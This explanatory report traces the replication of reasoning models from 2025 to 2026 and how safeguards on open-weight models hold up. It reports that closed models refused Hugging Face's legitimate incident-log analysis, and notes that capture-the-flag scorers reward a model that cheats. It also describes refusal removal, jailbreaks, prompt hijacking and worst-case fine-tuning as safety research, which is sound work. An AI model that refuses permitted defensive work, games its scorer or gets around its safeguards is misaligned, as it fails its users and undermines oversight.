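Here *ρ*ᵢ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making the correct answer up to 20% more probable raises the objective, but going further does not raise it any more. DeepSeek set a much looser limit in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, where ε was 10. Another term in the full formula penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

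An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers, which saves memory and computation and makes the method easier for smaller teams to adopt.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. Over 10,400 steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its answers grew much longer, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common, even though DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the required format. But DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web.

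R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand tidied-up traces, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate new solutions and kept the correct ones. It combined these with examples of ordinary writing and question-answering, about 800,000 in total, for another round of fine-tuning. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

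DeepSeek estimated that the processor time for R1-Zero, R1 and their data cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. A group without a strong base model could not have built R1 for that amount, because the estimate excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the base model, whose main training run cost about $5.6 million by the company's account.

DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the base model on synthetic text. But it also said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. US companies later made much stronger accusations about how Chinese laboratories used their models.

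### Why a strong teacher beats starting over

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples and released them. (Qwen is the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models.) To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained it by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It then compared the result with the distilled model of the same size:

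| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation also took much less computing. In the reinforcement-learning run, the model had to write more than five million answers, 512 at each step. Distillation took two or three passes through the 800,000 examples, which averaged about 5,400 tokens each. That is at most about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations by the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, less than 1% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

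The comparison covers only one base model and one reinforcement learning method, and it leaves out the cost of making R1. Even so, a 25-point gap on the AIME is strong evidence that anyone with access to a good teacher model should copy it instead of repeating its training. DeepSeek added that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Because distillation depends on a stronger teacher, it can help a follower catch up but probably not take the lead.

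R1's release also made OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning less effective. R1 had similar mathematical ability and showed its full reasoning traces, and its licence allowed replicators to train their own models on its output. They could also run it on their own machines.

### A thousand examples, or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest dataset that would produce a strong reasoning model. The team, mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed questions with faulty formatting and most questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

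Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. At the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed, this cost about $14, not counting data collection. The team also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer. Whenever it produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their program replaced the marker with the word "Wait", after which the model often found its own mistake. Repeating this too many times sent the model into loops.

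The table compares s1 with other models of the same size on AIME 2024. All of them derive from Qwen2.5.

| Model | Examples and teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No reasoning examples | 26.7% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000, from Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% |
| s1, without "Wait" | 1,000, from Gemini | 50.0% |
| s1, with "Wait" | 1,000, from Gemini | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000, from R1 | 63.3% |
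| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000, from R1 | 72.6% |

s1 beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, which scored 44.6%, and came close to Gemini itself, at 60.0%. On GPQA Diamond, however, it scored only 59.6% to o1-preview's 73.3%. Adding "Wait" was worth only two extra AIME problems, too few to say precisely how much it helps.

Careful selection mattered more than quantity. Choosing 1,000 questions at random, or taking only the longest traces, gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 added little benefit. Only 53.6% of the answers in the final set were correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted the model to learn how to work through a problem. A later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports, and 63% of the new answers were correct.

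Muennighoff and colleagues tested their model with software based on EleutherAI's harness. Google's service returned errors that prevented automated testing of Gemini, so the team typed the 30 AIME problems into Gemini's website by hand and skipped the two longer tests.

Hugging Face started Open-R1 within days of R1's release to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had kept private. It planned to distil R1 first, then reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally repeat the whole training sequence. In February 2025, the project published R1's traces for about 220,000 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them came close to DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size on MATH-500, but did less well on AIME 2024.

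*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between several universities and companies, was the largest of these efforts to publish its data. The team ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on how to choose questions, filter answers and pick a teacher model, and produced a dataset of 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the much larger R1, even though R1 outscored it on most tests. A developer that guards only its most capable model may therefore still supply good training material through a weaker one.

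### Rebuilding Deep Research in a day

In early February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with references. Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build an open version and published the code. Its programmers used OpenAI's o1 instead of training a model, and wrote a scaffold that let it plan a search, use a simple text browser, open files and write short programs to carry out each step. They took the browser and file reader from an earlier Microsoft project.

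Both groups reported results on GAIA, a set of questions that are easy to mark but usually take many steps of searching and calculation to answer. OpenAI's agent got about 67% right and Hugging Face's about 55%.

A day of programming thus recovered most of the product's performance. The remaining 12-point gap has at least two possible causes. The scaffold was written in a hurry, and OpenAI had trained the model behind Deep Research specifically to browse the web. The copy also depended on o1, so OpenAI could still see its requests and cut off access. OpenAI would lose that ability once somebody switched the scaffold to a good enough open-weight model, which only requires changing a setting.

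### Models that improve with random rewards

By the spring of 2025, many academic groups were using GRPO on Qwen models and reporting large gains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of the gain came from the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with 49.4% on MATH-500, in several ways that differed only in what earned a reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
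|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards carried no information about correctness.

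In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, the adjustments should cancel out, because random rewards favour no answer and each answer's advantage averages zero. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the program applies the limit to each token separately, as most do. A token with a probability of 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the upper limit, so clipping never stops an increase, but it does stop a decrease once the probability has fallen to 72%. Training on random rewards therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

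Qwen2.5-Math already wrote out solutions as Python code, which it cannot run but can follow through in text, in about 65% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it did so in more than 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, concludes that much of the effect of reinforcement learning on these models is to make them use this habit more.

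The habit cannot fully explain the gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the overall score to about 58%, a gain of only 8 points. Even with code in every answer, the gain would have been under 12 points, little more than half the gain from random rewards.

Part of the rest may have little to do with mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report that just replacing Qwen's usual prompt with an irrelevant one raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. The untrained model evidently scored well below its ability, so almost any change might have looked like an improvement.

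### Memory, clipping or a strong base model

Other researchers suspected that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic scorers, describes an experiment in which the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to complete the text. It correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. When the same researchers trained Qwen on a test it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers, and looks for signs of this switch in the model's internal layers.

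Shao and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains problems written after the developers collected the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

A third group of researchers objected that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything. They found that random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family, and attributed the gains to how strong the model was at the start. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. It also warns that one of the other studies left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can shift a Qwen-Math model's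 starting score considerably.

The most recent experiments used OLMo 2, whose developers had published its data and intermediate checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave one checkpoint random rewards for responding to meaningless strings of tokens. Some runs paired the string with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and others used the string alone. Accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions. The proposed explanation is that the instruction is enough to draw out some useful behaviour, which random updates may then reinforce by chance. Researchers could hardly have run this test on Qwen, whose training data is private.

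*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* makes a less controversial recommendation, which is to test any new method on several model families and compare the results with a run that uses meaningless rewards.

These doubts apply most to papers that report gains from reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model and an old test. They apply less to R1, which did not start from Qwen and solved three-quarters of the AIME 2025 problems. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates o1. The trained model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. This 13.5-point difference is much larger than any gain Shao and colleagues obtained from meaningless rewards on the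 same exam, although they used a later model.

s1 and the distilled models learned from worked examples, so the clipping dispute does not apply to them. They do raise a similar question about the base model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes s1's success with 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in Qwen's weights. If so, the replicators deserve less credit than their scores suggest, and Qwen's developers more. Qwen2.5-32B's original scores were also a very loose lower bound, since about $14 of fine-tuning and a one-word trick doubled its result on the AIME.

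### Open recipes by 2026

In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, including a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with all its data, code and checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls it the strongest fully open reasoning model and reports that it came close to Qwen 3 32B, a leading open-weight model of the same size, after training on a sixth as many tokens. Both claims rest on tests that Ai2 chose. In October 2026, Olmo 3 was still the latest entry in a list of fully open models for research by Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, though the K2 Team also released its much larger K2-Horizon models that year.

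Users can trace a passage of Olmo 3's reasoning back to similar text in its training data. Ai2 also released a 7-billion-parameter version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as R1-Zero was, so that researchers could study how the base model's training data affects the outcome. Both help with the question that "Spurious Rewards" raised, because researchers can check whether a test problem was in the data.

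By 2026, anyone could obtain a published algorithm, large collections of reasoning traces, and at least one complete example of the process from raw text to reasoning model. This method works best when a program can check the answer. DeepSeek found it hard to build reliable rewards for writing, and it had done little reinforcement learning on longer software projects because each attempt took too long to check. Developers have since begun to share ready-made tasks with automatic scorers, which should help more with software than with writing.

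The base model remains the expensive part, and replicators depend on companies that can afford to train one and are willing to publish it. Companies sometimes withhold the base model, as Alibaba did when it released only the finished version of Qwen 3 32B. Outsiders can distil from that version or train it further, but they cannot repeat its reasoning training from the same starting point.

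## 2025 to 2026: which safeguards survive when weights are public

Someone who downloads a model gets whatever the developer trained into its weights, but not the filters, monitoring and access rules of the developer's service. In 2025, developers, researchers and governments began to test how much protection remains when a model runs outside that service.

### In the weights or in the service

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a report on an open-weight model. The report distinguishes between model-level safeguards, which come from training, and system-level safeguards, which run outside the model. System-level safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous subjects.

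| Safeguard | Where it operates | What a downloader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Weights | Try to restore the knowledge through further training, or supply it in the prompt |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Remove them |
| Classifiers | Service | Run the model without them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Service | Avoid them by using a private machine |
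| Tiered access, which reserves some abilities for vetted users | Service | Ignore it |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Service | Keep using the old copy |

Anyone with a model's weights and some technical skill can remove its trained refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users will probably lack the skill or motive to do this, and that the main concern is a determined minority. It adds that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their developers monitor how people use them.

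### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate this by modifying the model as an attacker might, using its best training methods. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

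They first produced a version that almost never refused an unsafe request and kept its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, they trained it to answer questions using a web browser and to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the goal is to find a secret phrase. The model could use a command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

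The team compared the biology model with a no-refusal version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It compared the cybersecurity model only with o3.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
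| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better by more than chance would explain |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

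Some of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals. The released model scored zero on the written questions about threats because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model scored above the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as misjudging time limits or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being detected on a live system.

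OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the decision to publish the weights. One was whether attackers could train gpt-oss-120b to reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model fell short of High in both fields tested.

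OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, the standard that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed, by asking whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, which contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The biology comparison was fairly cautious, because the team gave the extra training only to gpt-oss and so probably overstated its lead over the other models. In cybersecurity, however, the team did not measure what gpt-oss added to existing open-weight models, so OpenAI had to rely on the model's low scores. Those scores may also understate what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly small datasets and simple scaffolds, and did not try restoring the hazardous text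 that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

### Each release becomes part of the next baseline

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged the objection that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. They still gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases. gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

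The baseline rose quickly in cybersecurity. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's five simulated attacks without hints, even after the extra training. Eleven months later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, another developer applying OpenAI's marginal test to cybersecurity that summer could have released a much more capable model than gpt-oss and argued that it added little.

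OpenAI's other question partly protects against this, because the High threshold does not rise when competitors publish better models. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. They thought even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

The same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a safeguard meant to last after release. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, reasoned that attackers would find it harder to extract dangerous knowledge from a model that had never learned it. It trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered text for one and filtered text for the others. The full filter worked in two stages:

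1. A program searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught.

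The team measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version, the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models then did no better than chance.

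The filtering did not appear to weaken the models outside biology. The team used EleutherAI's harness to test them on 53 MMLU subjects, common sense and reading, and found no overall loss. But these were small models that performed worse than others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the biology they had missed, fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about it over about 10,000 weight updates. The models substantially resisted this training throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had failed within several hundred updates or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these earlier safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

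Even 10,000 steps would not delay a determined attacker for long, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues thought finding suitable text would be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to conflict with this result. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced those datasets. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a subject from half the text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost all the text their filter connected with the subject.

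Filtering training data does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool might therefore find the information its developer had filtered out. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful subjects, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

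O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can find a text to give the model can also read it without the model. This limits the added danger, though less so for novices who need the text explained. In a closed service, the same weakness could be useful, because a developer could give vetted scientists access to a library of sensitive papers while keeping that knowledge out of the model.

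Removing facts also does little to control behaviour that requires no specialist knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving.

### Tamper resistance in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) shows that the alternatives to filtering remain limited. It reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods, which train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by other researchers. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and some leading methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Researchers have also begun looking for safeguards with mathematically provable limits, but have not yet demonstrated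 them on a frontier model.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in large commercial models. When O'Brien and colleagues published their study, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

Some Chinese developers weakened their models' offensive cyber abilities before publishing them in late 2026, following a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did this with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive material out of the training data offered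 a good balance of cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk.

Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than biology. Attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills, so removing them all would make a coding model much less useful. Because the weights of K3.1 Pro are public, outsiders could test how well the weakened models resist further training, but Ding and Anderson cite no such test.

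### What government testers found

Outside tests are especially important because many developers publish few of their own. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The firm found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those had results by release day. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the review included no comparable figure for US developers.

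In 2025, CAISI found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models that it thought might endanger US national security. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security, an American law and policy publication. The article favours direct action to weaken Chinese AI developers, so its summary is not a neutral one. Three assessments from the summer of 2026 give a more detailed account of newer models:

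| Model | Tester | What its safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AI Security Institute | Occasionally refused cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) |
| Kimi K3 | Both institutes | Did not prevent the model from attempting exploits or other offensive operations |

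UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports the British results. It also covers GLM-5.2 and concludes that safeguards barely hindered the tests of either model.

GLM-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on how the testers presented the work. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model usually refused them even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose, and the model attempted all ten. This is a serious gap because an attacker has no reason to reveal bad intentions. But security researchers also develop exploits, and a model that always refused these tasks would be of little use to them.

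The same distinction may help explain a harsher verdict from SaferAI, a non-profit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. In CAISI's own biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how willing the models were to help but not how useful their help was.

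CAISI tested the US models' refusals with their classifiers on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any. This was a fair comparison of what the public can use, but the classifiers may account for some of the difference, so it cannot show whether GLM-5.2's trained refusals were weaker. Z.AI's service may also have filters that CAISI did not test.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. This protection is more likely than refusals to last after release, because the person running the model benefits from keeping it.

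The two institutes first published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so the company could still have withheld them. The testers left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, CAISI did not try to measure the worst an attacker could do by changing the weights.

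### Independent research on open weights

Public weights also made much of this research possible. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with its competitors' models before deciding whether to publish. UK AISI says some safety research, including its own team's work on model transparency, requires access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what had changed inside them.

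The San Francisco company CTGT investigated whether political censorship passes from a model to its copies. It trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused politically sensitive questions or answered them in ways that favoured the Chinese government. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* cites a question about detention camps for Uyghurs. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of the camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in them.

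CTGT sells distilled models, though it says these do not derive from Chinese ones. It studied only one student model, built for financial work, so other copies may still be censored. But the result suggests that a distilled copy can lose restrictions its original had, and an overseer therefore cannot assume that testing the original also covers the copy.

### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agents had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their providers' services. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the services blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an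 attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they had refused much of the work.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the passwords and other credentials the attackers had reached, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on its own servers, the company did not have to send stolen credentials or other sensitive data to an outside company.

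GLM-5.2 handles offensive security material, which CAISI and SaferAI had counted against it but which was an advantage here. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and check, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but it also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed services.

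Providers could solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic has done by giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. That would help only defenders approved before an attack begins, and they would still have to send their logs to the provider. Defenders who run a model locally need no approval and do not have to share their logs, but the developer cannot restrict the model to defenders once its weights are public.

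## 2025 to 2026: evaluation tools also train and audit models

To train R1, DeepSeek needed tasks that a program could score. A benchmark with an automatic scorer is a set of such tasks, so once it is published, any developer can train on it.

### One scorer, two uses

Suppose a benchmark has a set of tasks, *x*, and a scorer, *r*, that marks each attempt, *τ*, with 1 for success or 0 for failure. The average score of a model with parameters θ is:

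*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*x*, *τ*)]

Here E means the average over the tasks and the model's attempts at them. An evaluator estimates *J* with θ fixed, while a developer using reinforcement learning changes θ to increase *J*. Both can use the same tasks, scaffold and scorer. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up that provides training software, calls training environments and tests of agents "basically the same thing".

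Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, turned ordinary software repairs into 2,438 training tasks. One task goes through these stages:

1. Someone reports a fault in a public Python project. A programmer fixes it and supplies unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly.
2. The researchers copy the fault report and the project as it stood before the fix. They keep the fix and the tests separately.
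3. They install everything the old code needs in an isolated container, then run the tests on the old code and on the programmer's fix. They keep the task only if the fix passes more tests.
4. In an evaluation, a model reads the report, looks through the files and edits the code. A program then runs the tests, and the evaluator records whether the model succeeded.
5. In training, the developer also saves everything the model did. The developer can fine-tune a model on the successful attempts, or use the test result as the reward in an algorithm such as GRPO.

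The third stage took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours. Other developers can skip this stage because the team published the finished containers, which take up six terabytes.

Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on only 491 successful attempts, averaging about 19,000 tokens each. Using the same scaffold before and after, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of similar repairs, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The training tasks came from different projects than the test, so the model had not simply memorised the repairs.

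However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the 491 attempts. The gain therefore came partly from distilling these closed models, using unit tests to select which of their attempts to copy. Further training on the Qwen model's own attempts did not help in this scaffold, although it did in another that guided the model through fixed steps. Training also made the model less likely to get stuck repeating the same action, which had happened in 29.4% of the test's tasks before training.

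Models trained in later environments scored higher. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports 51% on the same test for an open-weight system that made several attempts at each repair and chose one to submit. SWE-Gym's model had reached 32.0% with a similar selection step. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), the developers of Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 also trained their models on feedback from running code, though faulty unit tests limit how much a model can learn this way.

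The method works for offensive security too. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains of up to 9.9 percentage points on three benchmarks, though *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites 11.6 for the same work. The later paper also points out that the scorer in a capture-the-flag exercise checks whether the model found the secret phrase but not how, so a model that cheats during training gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

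### Shared training environments

Prime Intellect launched its Environments Hub in August 2025 to counter the closed systems of the large laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. Users upload environments as Python packages, which others can install with one command. According to Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* documentation, the Hub separates the tasks, which come with their own tools and rewards, from the harness in which the model runs, so developers can use the same tasks to test a model and to train it. The Hub has more than 2,500 environments, according to the company's page *Own Your Intelligence*. Meta and Hugging Face started a similar project, OpenEnv, in October 2025.

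Environments used to be hard to share because programmers wrote each one for a particular training system. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* adds that companies have begun to sell private environments to commercial laboratories, and warns that open models could fall behind without a public alternative. The main reason to expect free environments to help replicators more than they help the leading companies is that those companies can pay for their own, although they can use the free ones too.

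### Contamination and withheld tasks

Published test questions tend to end up in training data because developers collect text from across the web. BIG-bench's files contain a unique string of characters so that developers can find and remove them, but this works only if developers search for it. Shared environments create a less obvious problem, because a developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a test without ever seeing the test itself. The model may really improve, but its score will still exaggerate how well it handles other kinds of work.

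Evaluators can avoid this by keeping some tasks private, as METR does. Outsiders then can't check those tasks for mistakes and have to trust the evaluator. In 2023, people could trace LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores to differences in scoring only because all three testing programs were public.

A second reason to keep tasks on dangerous subjects secret is that a good set with correct answers may itself teach someone how to cause harm, and an automatic scorer makes the set useful for training models. The WMDP questions avoid this problem because they are fairly harmless in themselves. The UK AI Security Institute releases its Inspect software for free but not its most sensitive tasks.

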